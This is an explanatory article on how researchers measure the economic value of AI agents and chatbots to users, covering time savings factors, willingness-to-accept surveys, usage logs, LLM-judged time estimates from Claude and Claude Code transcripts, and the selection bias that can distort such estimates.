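# Measuring the economic value of AI agents to their users, and testing claims of productivity gains

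## What does it mean to say that an AI agent creates value for its user?

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks on its own, using tools such as a browser, files or a code editor. It creates value for a user when that person is better off with it than without it, after subtracting the fees and the time spent instructing and checking it. Companies sell agents for programming, research and office work, and often advertise them by the hours they save. Hours saved are not the same as value created, and much of the difficulty in measuring what agents are worth comes from this difference. Researchers have tried to measure the value in many ways, from asking people what payment would persuade them to give the tool up to looking for its effects in national accounts.

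### An assistant and an agent at the same job

Every Friday, an analyst at a wholesale company spends four hours preparing a sales report. The analyst downloads the week's orders from a database, removes the duplicates, totals the sales by region, draws two charts, writes a page of commentary and emails the report to the sales managers.

An AI assistant, such as a chatbot or suggestion tool, gives answers or suggestions, and the person carries out the steps. An analyst using an assistant to report on orders might ask for a spreadsheet formula, paste it in, find that it fails, ask for a better one, and later ask for a draft of the commentary. With an agent, the analyst writes one instruction and comes back to read the report. The agent logs in to the database, runs the code that cleans and totals the orders, draws the charts, writes the commentary and saves the report in a shared folder.

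The difference between an assistant and an agent is a matter of degree. The AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, which covers 30 agent products, lists four traits of an agent: it works with little human oversight, pursues a broad goal by planning its own smaller ones, acts on the world through tools, and copes with vague instructions. Many products can work either way. The distinction matters for measurement because an assistant's user is busy the whole time, so timing the user captures nearly everything, whereas an agent's user is busy at the start and end and may do something else in between.

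### From use to value

Suppose the company has ten such analysts and buys each one access to an agent. Each analyst now spends 10 minutes describing the report, 35 minutes checking it and 15 minutes correcting it, for a total of one hour instead of four. The time savings factor (the time without AI divided by the time with it) is four. At $50 an hour, a manager might estimate the gain at $1,500 a week (ten analysts × three hours × $50).

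That calculation holds only if people use the agent, it saves them time, they spend that time on something worthwhile, output rises as a result, and someone gains from the extra output. Value can be lost at any of these steps.

Six of the ten analysts use the agent. The others distrust it or never set it up, so the 30 hours become 18. Employers have some influence over use. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) found much higher use of chatbots among Danish workers whose employers encouraged it.

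In a bad week, the agent counts returned goods as sales, and one of the six analysts spends three hours finding the error. This cancels that analyst's saving and reduces the total to 15 hours. A claim will overstate the gain if it ignores the time spent describing the task, checking the output and repairing errors. *Work Agents (2026)*, a survey of research on agents for professional work, includes all three in the cost of using an agent.

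The analysts spend five of the 15 hours on longer breaks and a lighter Friday, and the other ten on other work. Survey results differ on how common each outcome is. Most chatbot users in the Danish study said they moved saved time to other tasks, while Suh and Oh (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, concluded that Korean workers took the gain mainly as leisure on the job. Both studies rely on workers' self-reports, and neither separates agents from other AI tools.

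More work does not always mean more output. Four of the ten hours go to extra charts, which the agent has made quicker to produce but which the managers skip. (Economists call a shift towards work that has become quicker task substitution.) The other six go to phoning customers who have stopped ordering. After the cost of the goods, the resulting orders are worth $70 an hour to the company, or $420 in total, provided the warehouse can ship them. If the warehouse is already at capacity, the calls lead to late deliveries. Similarly, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found that large increases in code written led to much smaller increases in software released.

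Finally, the company pays $200 for ten subscriptions to the agent at $20 a week each, which leaves $220 of the $1,500 that the manager expected.

These numbers are invented, and the loss could be smaller. Value can also exceed the time saved. If the report arrives at noon on Friday and a manager spots a shortage before the weekend, the agent has earned money that a count of hours saved would not include. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, makes the same point in a 2026 survey of technical workers. It notes that measures of speed can miss the more valuable work that AI makes possible, though it expects them to overstate value on balance.

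### Productivity, output, quality, cost and surplus

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Office of Productivity and Technology* defines productivity in the agency's handbook of methods as a comparison of the quantity of goods and services produced with the quantity of inputs used to produce them. Labour productivity divides output by hours worked. Total factor productivity divides output by a wider set of inputs, which can include machines, software, energy, materials and bought-in services.

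Output in this sense means the goods and services themselves. The wholesaler's output is the goods it delivers, and the sales report is only a step on the way. Suppose the company has 100 employees who together work 4,000 hours a week and add $400,000 of value, or $100 an hour. The extra $420 raises labour productivity by about 0.1%, even though ten people have an agent that makes one of their tasks four times as fast. The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes no productivity figures by occupation for a related reason. Its *Questions and Answers* explains that several occupations usually combine to make one product, and nobody can reliably say how much of it each group made.

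The official productivity ratio counts paid coffee breaks as hours worked. The five hours the analysts took as rest therefore leave measured productivity unchanged, although the analysts are better off. For this reason, Suh and Oh argue that standard productivity measures may understate what AI does for workers.

Quality is how well the product does its job, for example whether the totals are right, the comment is clear, or the report arrives in time. In principle, statisticians count better quality as more output by adjusting the prices they use to remove inflation. Coyle and Poquiz (2025), in *Making AI Count*, argue that this works tolerably for cars, whose features are visible and fairly stable, but badly for AI services, which improve quickly and in intangible ways.

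Cost is everything someone gives up to get the result. The labour cost of one report falls from $200 to $50, and the subscription adds $20, so the total falls from $200 to $70. Set-up time and damage from errors missed in checking also count, though companies find them harder to see.

*What is generative AI worth?* (Nguyen) defines consumer surplus as the gap between the highest price a person would pay for a good and the price they do pay. If the analyst also uses an agent at home to plan holidays, would pay up to $30 a month for it and pays $20, the surplus is $10 a month. If the agent were free, the whole $30 would be surplus, and gross domestic product (GDP) would largely omit it because it values goods at their market prices.

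### Who keeps the gain

"The user" may mean the analyst who types the instruction or the company that pays for the agent, and a gain for one can leave the other no better off, or worse off. The analyst may gain easier work, a raise or a better job later on. The company gains if sales rise or if the same work needs fewer paid hours. Customers gain through lower prices or quicker service, and the AI vendor gains through its fees.

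The split depends heavily on competition. If rival wholesalers buy the same agent and phone the same customers, they will undercut one another until most of the $420 has gone to the customers. *AI and the Extended Workday* (Jiang, Park and colleagues, 2025) similarly finds that workers with little bargaining power tend to lose the gains to employers or consumers, and that many also work longer hours. For consumer chatbots, *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) estimates that users receive far more value than the vendors earn in revenue.

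Who captures the value also affects how to interpret measures of it. METR notes that employees' own willingness to pay for AI tools at work is a poor guide to the tools' worth, because the employer captures most of the value. Revenue can also mislead. Coyle and Poquiz give the example of a law firm that uses AI to draft contracts in minutes, when it used to bill for hours of work. The firm's revenue may fall while its clients get equally good contracts sooner, and in the national accounts that can look like a decline.

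### Compared with what?

Every figure so far depends on a counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the AI. Nobody can observe this, because an analyst who used the agent to write a report did not also write the same report by hand. Researchers have to compare against something else, and a poor comparison can produce a large apparent effect when the agent had none.

Teaching material from J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in randomised evaluations, explains the problem using a workplace wellness programme. An employer offers the programme, some staff join, and someone compares how often joiners and non-joiners go to the gym. According to J-PAL's *Why Randomize*, the comparison is fair only if the joiners would have gone as often as the others without the programme. But the joiners may be younger or live closer to the gym, and so might have gone more often anyway.

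Put numbers on it. Joiners go eight times a month and non-joiners three times, a difference of five visits. If the joiners would have gone six times anyway, the programme added two visits and the remaining three come from who chose to join. This is a selection effect: a bias that arises when the people or tasks observed differ systematically from those left out. The economist Pischke writes the general rule as an equation:

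observed difference = causal effect + selection bias

In the gym example, the difference of five visits has two parts: 8 − 3 = (8 − 6) + (6 − 3). We can observe the 8 and the 3 but not the 6, which is the counterfactual, and without it we can't tell how large each part is.

Selection bias can even reverse the sign of an estimated effect. *Selection Bias and the Experimental Ideal* (Jakiela, 2025) uses survey data in which Americans who had recently stayed in hospital rated their health at 3.21 on average, against 3.93 for everyone else, on a scale where higher means healthier. The gap is this large because people who go to hospital tend to be sicker already.

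It is easy to make the same mistake with AI tools. Humlum and Vestergaard warn that early adopters in their Danish data may be younger, more able or already on their way to higher pay. Users also choose which tasks to give an agent. When analysts give it the reports it does well and keep the awkward ones, the average saving on the reports it receives is a poor guide to the saving on the rest. Yang faces this problem in *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* when comparing an agent with a search tool, because people may bring different requests to each.

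Random assignment removes selection bias. If 200 analysts draw lots and the 100 winners get the agent, then ability, age and enthusiasm don't affect who gets it. On average, the two groups would have done equally well without the agent, so the selection term in Pischke's equation is zero. J-PAL's *Why & When to Randomize* describes the aim as a comparison group that does not differ systematically from the treated group at the outset. On average, the lottery balances even traits that nobody measured, which statistical adjustment cannot guarantee.

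A lottery removes selection only on average. With ten analysts, one gifted person among the winners could change the result, so the sample must be large enough. Researchers must also compare the groups as the lottery formed them. If 40 of the 100 winners never open the agent and the researcher drops them, selection returns.

When researchers can't assign access by lottery, they use other comparisons. A before-and-after comparison assumes that nothing else relevant changed in the meantime. Matching compares each user with a similar non-user and assumes that the two are alike in every relevant way. Difference-in-differences, which the Danish study uses, compares the change among users with the change among non-users. This removes lasting gaps between the groups, but it assumes that both would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

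### Five kinds of evidence

**Choices and spending.** Researchers find out what people pay for a tool, or the smallest payment they would accept to give it up for a set period (their "willingness to accept"). Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked Americans whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in return for a sum between $1 and $500. The method assumes that people know what the tool is worth to them, would do what they say they would, and receive the value themselves.

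A vendor's usage logs record what people asked for and what the system did across millions of real tasks. They don't record how long a person would have taken without AI, so someone has to estimate it, often with an LLM judge (a language model that rates the transcripts). Analysts must also assume that the logged tasks resemble the rest of the job, although people turn to AI where it helps them most, as the Windfall Trust's *Mismeasuring productivity and agents* points out.

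In an experiment, researchers randomly assign the tool to people or tasks and measure the difference in time, quality or output. This comparison is sound, but applying the result to other workers, other tasks or newer versions of the tool requires assuming that the effect would be similar. METR also notes that experiments are very expensive.

In surveys, workers or managers report how much time they save or how much more they produce with AI. Surveys are cheap and can cover any occupation, but they are reliable only if people can accurately imagine a month of their own work without AI. Developers in an earlier METR experiment overestimated how much AI had helped them, even on tasks they had just finished.

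Company and national data, such as sales, payrolls, hours and GDP, come closest to the outcomes that employers and governments care about. But a researcher who credits agents with a change in these figures must assume that nothing else explains it, such as a new manager, a price rise or a good year. The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes no separate measure of AI's contribution, so any gain from agents is counted in total factor productivity, along with gains from better management and economies of scale.

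## What do people's choices and spending reveal about the worth of AI tools?

Economists usually judge what a good is worth to people by what they pay for it. Most users of AI chatbots pay nothing, so sales are a poor guide to the tools' value. Researchers therefore measure willingness to accept, by offering people money to go without the tool.

### Pricing something free

In a choice experiment, each person receives one offer, such as $20 to give up all AI tools for a month, and answers yes or no. The researchers pick the amount at random, so the people who see $20 and the people who see $200 differ only by chance. Plotting the share of people who refuse each amount, and so keep the tools, gives a demand curve.

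Suppose the smallest monthly payments five users would accept to give up AI are $1, $4, $10, $60 and $300. Two of them would accept an offer of $5, and four would accept $100. The average is $75 a month, and the median (the middle person's figure) is $10. If these five represented 1,000 users, AI would be worth $75 × 1,000 × 12, or $900,000 a year, to the whole group. The total is calculated from the average because the average is the sum of everyone's valuations divided by the number of users. But the average depends heavily on the highest valuation. If the user with the $300 valuation would accept $100 instead, the average drops to $35, while the median stays at $10.

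Researchers can't see the five separate sums from yes-or-no answers, so they calculate the average as the area under the demand curve. For each extra dollar offered, they add the share of people who would still refuse. Collis, in *Measuring the consumer benefits of digital technologies and AI*, gives seven points on such a curve for American users of generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code on request). The figures in the last column below come from joining those points with straight lines and assuming that everyone would keep AI if offered nothing.

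| Monthly offer | Share who would keep AI | Value added since the previous offer |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 55.9% | $0.78 |
| $3 | 50.6% | $1.07 |
| $7 | 46.5% | $1.94 |
| $20 | 42.1% | $5.76 |
| $55 | 28.4% | $12.34 |
| $150 | 27.5% | $26.55 |
| $400 | 12.2% | $49.63 |

The pieces add up to about $98, the average Collis reports. Half of that comes from the part of the curve between $150 and $400, which is based on only two points. Almost half of users would give up AI for $3.

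Collis multiplies $98 a month by 82.3 million users to get $97 billion for 2024. In a newspaper article quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025), Collis and the economist Erik Brynjolfsson compare that figure with roughly $7 billion of US revenue at four AI companies. The economics blog Sex, Drugs and Economics (2025) calculates that $97 billion is about 0.33% of US GDP, but warns against the comparison because GDP measures production and the $97 billion is closer to a measure of consumer surplus.

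The answers are also net of any subscription, because someone who gives up a paid tool saves the fee.

### The Stanford estimate

Brynjolfsson and colleagues at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab published the fullest version of this exercise in April 2026. In March, they had surveyed 2,000 American adults who already used generative AI, and kept 1,908 responses after quality checks. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys, with quotas for age, gender and ethnicity. Each participant saw one of seven amounts between $1 and $500.

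To turn the answers into a smooth curve, the team fitted a logit model, a standard formula for yes-or-no outcomes:

share accepting an offer of p dollars = Λ(α + β ln p), where Λ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The numbers α and β come from the data. The median is the offer that half of users would accept. At that offer the expression in brackets is zero, so the median equals e^(−α/β). The average is the area under the curve of refusals from $0 to $500.

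The average was $124.50 a month, up from $98 in a July 2025 survey of 1,491 people. The median was about $11.40, up from $3.39 (elsewhere the paper gives the earlier median as $2.27). With 115 million adult users, the national total was $172 billion a year, up from $116 billion in July 2025. The $116 billion total is higher than Collis's $97 billion only because it counts more users, since both use the $98 average.

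The lab's website splits growth in the total into the parts due to higher valuations, to more users, and to both at once. By that method, higher valuations account for about $31 billion of the $56 billion rise to March 2026 and new users for about $19 billion. In their July 2026 update, Brynjolfsson and colleagues put the total at $183 billion, with all the growth since March coming from new users while the value per person slipped slightly.

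The team capped every valuation in the $172 billion estimate at $500, and 12% of respondents refused even that amount. If those refusals were sincere, the estimate is too low, as the researchers point out. But the refusers also account for about $60 of the $124.50 average (12% × $500). If the seven offers went out equally often, only about 270 people saw the $500 offer, and about 33 of them turned it down. The fitted curve draws on everyone's answers, so the total doesn't depend on those 33 people alone, but a few dozen careless or defiant refusals would still move it by tens of billions of dollars.

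Frequency of use predicted valuations best. After adjusting for other traits, the median was about $37 a month higher for regular users than for infrequent users. It was also about $9 higher for people who used AI at work, about $9 higher for men, and about $19 higher for Asian people. People who used AI for technical help such as coding also valued it more. Valuations did not clearly differ by whether people used AI for writing, whether they had a college degree, or which chatbot they used. The median for paid subscribers was only about $3 higher, perhaps because they would also save the fee if they quit. These associations don't show whether frequent use makes people value AI more or whether people use it often because it suits their work.

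### Nobody had to give anything up

The Stanford respondents were not paid for agreeing to give up their chatbots, and they kept them whatever they answered. Their answers are therefore stated preferences, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that people may respond differently to a real offer. They argue that this bias probably affects every survey in the series, so changes over time are more trustworthy than the estimated value in any one survey. They leave a comparison with real behaviour to future work.

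Collis reports that valuations of Facebook with real money at stake were 3.5 times the hypothetical ones, although one might expect real money to lower them. Nobody has shown that the same holds for AI, so the size and direction of the bias in hypothetical valuations of AI tools are unknown.

Researchers can attach real stakes to questions about what people would pay. *PRISM-X* (2026), a study of personalised AI models, had participants talk to four assistants and state the most they would pay for a weekly subscription to each. The researchers then picked one assistant at random. Anyone whose bid at least matched the cost of providing it got access at that cost, and anyone who bid less got nothing. Participants had reason to bid honestly because their bid determined whether they bought the subscription but didn't affect its price. For example, someone who valued a subscription at £3 but bid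 £2 would miss out if it cost £2.50.

An experiment that pays people to stop using AI is harder to run, because someone who gives up ChatGPT can switch to another chatbot, and the researchers would need some way to check for this.

### Why do so few users pay $20?

In *What AI is actually worth*, the blogger stevenc81 argues that the Stanford total is five to ten times too high. About 900 million people used ChatGPT each week in February 2026, but only about 50 million paid for it. The blogger doubts that the typical user values AI at $124.50 a month when 94% of users decline to pay $20.

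Part of the answer is that the median user values AI at $11.40, far below $124.50, so the survey implies that most users would decline to pay $20. On Collis's curve, about 42% of users would turn down $20 to give up AI. In the Stanford sample, 25.5% had a paid plan, including plans that an employer paid for. The gap between 42% and 25.5% is much narrower than the one between 100% and 6%.

The 6% also describes a different population. The Decoder's *Only 5 percent of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users pay* reports that almost 90% of those users live outside the United States and Canada, many of them in poorer countries. The paying share has since risen. *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026) puts it at about one weekly user in twelve, though the new count includes business subscriptions and the February one did not.

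More importantly, a $20 monthly subscription buys only the difference between the paid version and the free one. If the free version is worth $60 a month to you and the paid version $70, you will refuse to pay $20 for the upgrade, but you will also refuse $50 a month to give up AI altogether. As the free version improves, whether people pay reveals less about how much they value AI overall. On 10 August 2026 OpenAI removed the cap on text chats in free ChatGPT, according to *ChatGPT付费用户5000万多吗？* by the Chinese technology outlet 数码速览 (2026).

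The Stanford question is about losing every AI tool at once. Losing only one would matter much less, since there are free rivals and the average respondent used 2.6 tools. The $172 billion is therefore an estimate for chatbots as a category, and separate valuations of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude shouldn't be expected to add up to it. The blogger would lower the figure further because people could use search engines and Wikipedia instead, but the survey question leaves those available, and respondents may already have allowed for them.

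The blogger's strongest point is that people generally ask for more to give something up than they would pay to get it. The blogger cites a 2002 review by Horowitz and McConnell that found an average ratio of about seven to one. Dividing $124.50 by seven gives about $18 a month, or roughly $25 billion a year nationally. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite the same review but reply that users already have these tools, so the compensation they would want is the right measure of what they would lose. Both numbers can be correct. A company setting its prices needs to know what people would pay, while someone asking how much worse off Americans would be without chatbots has reason to use the larger figure. The ratio is an average across many other goods, so it can't be used to convert one figure into the other for AI.

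The blogger's final estimate of about $25 billion, with a range from $5 billion to $60 billion, is less rigorous than it looks, because the seven-to-one adjustment alone gives $25 billion, without the other three deductions. One of those deductions replaces the average with the median, which would give $16 billion. The median is the wrong basis for a total, as the village example shows, but the concern behind using it is fair because so few people account for so much of the average.

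### A slice of salary

METR's 2026 survey covered 349 technical workers, a group with much more at stake. The median respondent would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. For someone earning $120,000 a year, that is $2,900 out of a monthly $10,000, or about 250 times the Stanford median.

METR asked people what they would give up to keep using AI, partly to check their estimates of how much value it adds to their work. If AI doubles that value, as some respondents believed, they should be willing to give up a lot to keep it. On average, the answers were consistent with the estimates, but METR calls the evidence weak.

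The main reason is that the employer captures most of the value. A worker considering only their own finances would offer little for the tool, however much it earned for the company. That would make 29% too low as a measure of AI's full value, but it leaves unclear why the number is so high. Perhaps people enjoy the work more with AI, fear falling behind colleagues, or didn't think hard about losing $2,900.

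The data are also rough. METR had an AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, estimate people's salaries from their employer and location instead of asking for them, and checked the estimates only lightly. Individual answers varied enormously, and some people offered more than their estimated wage.

METR would now take AI away from some respondents for a month, so that their answers had consequences, and would ask employers what the tools are worth to them. It would also ask about other work tools, and suggests that it might have asked about the internet and people's calendar systems. Adding those questions would be easy and informative, because if workers would also give up a quarter of their pay for a calendar, the 29% figure is weak evidence of AI's value. Some developers have already given up pay by turning down research tasks that they would have had to do without AI.

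### What people use and pay for

Observing what people do avoids the problem of hypothetical answers. Someone who keeps using or paying for a tool presumably expects to get something out of it.

The largest early record of agent use comes from Perplexity, an AI search company. In *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents*, Yang, Yonack and colleagues (2025) studied Comet, Perplexity's web browser, whose built-in agent can click, type and act on websites for the user. Their data cover millions of users and hundreds of millions of queries between 9 July and 22 October 2025, excluding business accounts. They counted a query as agentic only if the agent took control of the browser or acted in another application, such as email, so web searches alone didn't count.

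Use was concentrated among enthusiasts. People with access from the first day, who were mostly subscribers to Perplexity's $200-a-month plan or picked from a waiting list, were 4% of users but made 19% of agentic queries. On average they made nine times as many agentic queries as people who got access when Comet opened to everyone on 2 October. Much of that gap may reflect time, since the first group had 105 days to make queries and the last group had 20. Per day of access, the first group made less than twice as many.

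People in digital technology made 30% of the agentic queries and students 16%. Relative to their numbers, people in marketing and sales used the agent most. Across countries, use rose strongly with income per head. These differences reflect who found the agent worth trying, but also who could afford it, who works mostly in a browser, and who heard about it first.

Personal errands and interests accounted for 55% of agentic queries, professional work for 30% and education for 16%. Productivity tasks, such as editing documents and managing accounts and email, were the biggest topic, at 36%. The most common single task was help with course exercises, at 9%. People were cautious about what they delegated. Among queries about flights and other transport, 93% involved searching and under 10% involved booking. Among queries about shopping for goods, about 72% involved searching for products and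 20% involved adding something to a basket. If users let an agent search but make the purchase themselves, it may save them less time than the number of tasks it does would suggest.

Users who asked for help with productivity, learning or careers tended to make their next agentic query on the same topic, while those who asked about travel were the least likely to do so. Travel and media made up a smaller share of all queries than of first queries, and productivity, learning and careers made up a larger share. Yang and colleagues interpret this as a shift towards more cognitive work. Some of the difference may reflect who was asking, because each person has only one first query but heavy users supply most of the rest. The new university term also began during the study, just as Perplexity was promoting Comet to students.

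None of this measures how many people stopped using the agent, which would be more informative. The researchers leave the economic value of agent use for future work, and Yang came closer to measuring it in the later comparison of an agent with a search tool. For chatbots, OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people use ChatGPT more often and for a wider range of tasks over time. That is some evidence that people don't use it only because it is new, though it comes from the company selling the product.

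Spending is stronger evidence, and it has grown fast. Airefs, a software vendor that compiles such figures, puts OpenAI's annualised revenue at about $50 billion at the end of September 2026. A buyer who renews a $20 subscription probably gets at least $20 of value from it, so revenue gives a rough minimum. But this is the minimum value to the buyer, and the buyer of a business subscription is a manager who may be acting on a vendor's promises or on fear of competitors. Choices between plans also show how much people value particular features. Muppidi reports in *OpenAI Sees $8 ChatGPT Driving Consumer Subscribers to 122 Million This Year* that OpenAI expected tens of millions of subscribers to switch to an $8 plan with advertising. If the forecast was right, many people who paid $20 valued the extra features at less than the $12 difference.

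### Where use and value part ways

People can use a tool heavily without gaining much from it. Someone may open a chatbot out of habit, or try an agent for a month because it is new. At work, a manager may require it, and an employer who counts AI use in performance reviews will get more use whether or not the work improves. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 41% of individuals used generative AI for work in November 2025, and that about 18% of firms had adopted AI by the end of that year. Neither figure shows how many people chose the tool and how many were told to use it.

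Habit also distorts the valuations. An analyst who has let an agent write every spreadsheet formula for two years may have forgotten how to write one, and would want more money to go without the agent. A survey would record that lost skill as an increase in the value of AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues list loss of expertise and "digital addiction" among the effects that their total leaves out. Competition can also inflate valuations. If all job applicants use AI to polish their letters, each would want a lot of money to be the only one without it, even if they would all be no worse off had nobody used it.

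The larger problem for valuing agents is that the Stanford and METR figures cover AI tools in general. People who give up "all AI tools" lose the chatbot as well as the agent, and the chatbot may well account for most of the $172 billion. To value the agent separately, researchers would have to offer people money to give up only the agent and keep the chatbot. Subscription figures are unlikely to show the agent's separate value, because companies sell the two together. OpenAI, for example, announced its 100 million paying subscribers while rolling out Dots, an always-on agent, to users who already paid for ChatGPT.

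## How are time savings estimated from records of AI use?

Usage records let researchers study agents separately from chatbots, which a survey about giving up "all AI tools" doesn't allow. But the records don't show how long the work would have taken without AI. Researchers have estimated that time for a chatbot, a coding agent and a general office agent, using a different method for each.

Some of them report a time savings factor, and others the share of time saved:

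share saved = 1 − (time with AI / time without AI)

Saving half the time is a speedup of 2 times, saving 80% is 5 times, and saving 90% is 10 times. When the savings are large, small errors in the recorded time change the speedup a lot. If a job would take 100 minutes by hand and the records show 10 minutes with AI, the speedup is 10 times. If the user also spent 10 minutes that nobody recorded, it is 5 times.

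### Asking Claude to time 100,000 chats

Estimates usually follow the method of Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025). The company, which makes Claude, sampled 100,000 conversations from free and paid accounts on its chat website. It gave Claude the transcripts and asked how many hours a competent professional with the right skills, background information and tools would need to do what Claude had done. It also asked how many minutes the user had spent, counting typing, reading, thinking and any directly relevant work outside the chat, such as running the code.

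Claude therefore estimated both terms of the ratio. The user's time was not timed directly, so Claude inferred it from the number and content of the messages.

Anthropic then matched the conversations to tasks in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people in each occupation do. It multiplied the median time for each task by the occupation's average wage. On average, a task would have taken a professional about 1.4 hours and cost $55 in wages. With Claude, people finished in about 80% less time, which implies roughly 17 minutes per task.

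The savings varied widely by task. Claude estimated that one curriculum development task would take 4.5 hours without AI and 11 minutes with it. The saving was about 95% for compiling information from reports but only 20% for checking diagnostic images, probably because experts already do that quickly. Anthropic then extrapolated from these figures to US economic growth, which requires many more assumptions.

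The company ran two checks on the estimates of time without AI. First, it tested different wordings of the question on 1,800 conversations that users had agreed to share. One version asked about an "employee with appropriate skills" and another about a "skilled professional". The answers correlated at between 0.89 and 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement. The wording therefore matters little, but consistent estimates can still be wrong.

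The harder check used tasks from open-source software projects, logged in a work-tracking program called JIRA. Developers had estimated how long each task would take and later recorded the actual hours. Claude Sonnet 4.5 estimated the length of 1,000 of these tasks from their titles and descriptions alone. Its estimates had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the actual times. (Rank correlation measures how well two lists agree on the order of the tasks, from 0 for no relation to 1 for the same order.) The developers, who knew the code, scored 0.50.

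By that measure, Claude did almost as well as the developers. The gap is wider on the correlation between the logarithms of estimated and real times, which reflects the size of the differences as well as the order. Claude scored 0.46 and the developers 0.67. Showing Claude ten tasks with their real durations raised its score only slightly, to 0.48, and lowered its rank correlation to 0.39.

Claude also overestimated how long short tasks take and underestimated long ones. For example, if it estimates 45 minutes for a 15-minute job that someone finishes with AI in 5 minutes, the estimated speedup is 9 times, but the true speedup is 3 times. If it estimates 8 hours for a 20-hour job that someone finishes with AI in 4 hours, the estimated speedup is 2 times, but the true speedup is 5 times. Overestimates were more common in the JIRA test. Since most chats seem to involve fairly short tasks, the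 error probably makes Claude look more useful than it is.

Neither check would reveal a uniform error. If Claude doubled all its estimates, the correlations would stay the same, but every time savings factor would double. Anthropic recommends the estimates mainly for comparing tasks and tracking changes over time, and the evidence supports those uses. The evidence is much weaker for the 80% figure, which is a claim about absolute size.

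Estimates from chat records can also miss work done after the chat. A teacher who gets a curriculum in 11 minutes still has to check it, correct it and adapt it to the class, perhaps in another chat the next day. Anthropic's prompt asks Claude to allow for work outside the conversation, but Claude can't see that work. Anthropic accepts that its figures may therefore overstate current gains. It notes that randomised experiments have typically found smaller savings, including 56%, 40%, 26% and 14%, and sometimes a loss, but adds that those experiments tested earlier models.

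Using an imagined professional as the comparison could also make the estimate too low or too high. Someone with no legal training who drafts a letter with Claude would otherwise have had to find and brief a lawyer, and the estimate leaves out that effort. But the lawyer's letter might have been better, in which case the estimate overstates the benefit of using Claude.

Anthropic was studying its own product, Claude, and used Claude to make the judgments. It did publish its prompts, test Claude on records from outside the company and list most of these problems itself. But outsiders can't read the chats, so they can't check individual judgments.

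A follow-up shows how much the result depends on method. Using a million chats from November 2025, Anthropic (2026) estimated that the average task would take 3.1 hours without AI and about 15 minutes with it. That is a speedup of 12 times, compared with the 5 implied by the earlier study. People are unlikely to have moved so quickly to tasks twice as long. Some of the difference probably comes from the averaging, because the earlier study took the median for each type of task, which gives less weight to very long jobs. The company had also changed the prompts slightly. It claims only "directional accuracy" for measures of this kind, and it added an estimate of how often Claude succeeds, which the time savings don't take into account.

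The transcripts are also becoming less informative about the user. In its June report, Anthropic (2026) found that the median chat that produces a blog post or article has 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median session that does the same in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, has a single human prompt. Thirteen rounds give a judge some evidence for estimating the user's time, but with only one prompt it may not be able to tell whether the user spent an hour checking the result or never looked at it.

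### Timing seven people with a coding agent

In February 2026, METR's Amy Deng applied the method to 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of METR's technical staff had produced in January 2026. Deng took the time spent with AI from the records instead of asking a model to estimate it.

To measure time spent with AI, Deng counted the 10-minute windows in which the person typed at least one message. Someone who types at 9:02 and 9:24 in one session and at 9:05 in another has two windows, or 20 minutes, because overlapping sessions count only once. This method is more reliable than a model's guess. It can still overestimate the time, since a ten-second message counts as ten minutes, or underestimate it, since half an hour spent reading the agent's code without typing may not count at all.

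To estimate the time without AI, Deng first had one model, GPT-4o, summarise the agent's side of each transcript while leaving the changes to the code intact. Another, GPT-5, then estimated how long an experienced engineer who already knew the project would have needed to produce the successful output. Deng told this judge to leave out:

- work that the user rejected
- requests that the user dropped in favour of something else
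- setting up and managing agents
- explanations of code that the agent had just written
- repairs to trivial bugs that an experienced engineer would not have introduced
- the writing-up of long plans, as opposed to arriving at the design

Without these rules, an agent that builds a feature, breaks it and repairs it would get credit for three jobs. The judge works out what succeeded from the user's behaviour. Work counts as a success if the user says thanks, builds on it or moves on without complaint, and as a failure if the user asks for a fix or a reversal.

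Deng compared the judge's estimates with 34 human estimates. Four staff members estimated 26 of their own transcripts, and one estimated another eight from the finished code changes and task descriptions. On average, the judge came within a factor of two to three of the human figure, with occasional larger misses. The correlation of the logarithms was 0.83, which Deng notes is higher than the 0.46 to 0.48 for Claude and the 0.67 for developers in Anthropic's JIRA test. But this comparison favors the judge, because Anthropic compared estimates with tracked hours, while METR compared them with human estimates, which are easier to match.

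Allowing for day-to-day variation, the factors ranged from about 1.5 to about 13. The table gives each person's central figure and the average number of main agents they had running at once, not counting the helpers those agents start.

| Staff member | Time savings factor | Agents at once | Hours a day with Claude Code | Active days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11.6 | 2.32 | 11.3 | 26 |
| B | 6.3 | 1.52 | 4.1 | 19 |
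| C | 5.1 | 1.40 | 3.9 | 18 |
| D | 3.9 | 1.17 | 2.0 | 11 |
| E | 3.3 | 1.19 | 3.0 | 20 |
| F | 3.2 | 1.26 | 3.2 | 20 |
| G | 2.1 | 1.05 | 1.3 | 11 |

Staff member A stands out because multiplying A's factor by A's hours gives roughly 130 hours of unassisted work per day, more than three ordinary working weeks. A often has ten or more sessions open and writes detailed plans so that agents can sometimes run alone for one to three hours while A starts others. In the most extreme transcript, A sent two messages asking an agent to evaluate 23 software tools against a specification. The judge estimated that this would take 785 minutes by hand, 196 times the few minutes that the method counted as A's time.

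Concurrency, the number of agents one person runs at the same time, raises the factor because the time spent on different tasks overlaps. Suppose three tasks would each take three hours by hand, and each keeps the user busy for an hour with an agent. Done one after another, they take three hours instead of nine, a factor of 3. If the user overlaps them and finishes all three in 90 minutes, the factor is 6. Deng found that people with higher concurrency had higher factors, but could not tell from seven people whether concurrency caused the difference. People who run many agents may also choose tasks that suit agents, or tasks of lower value.

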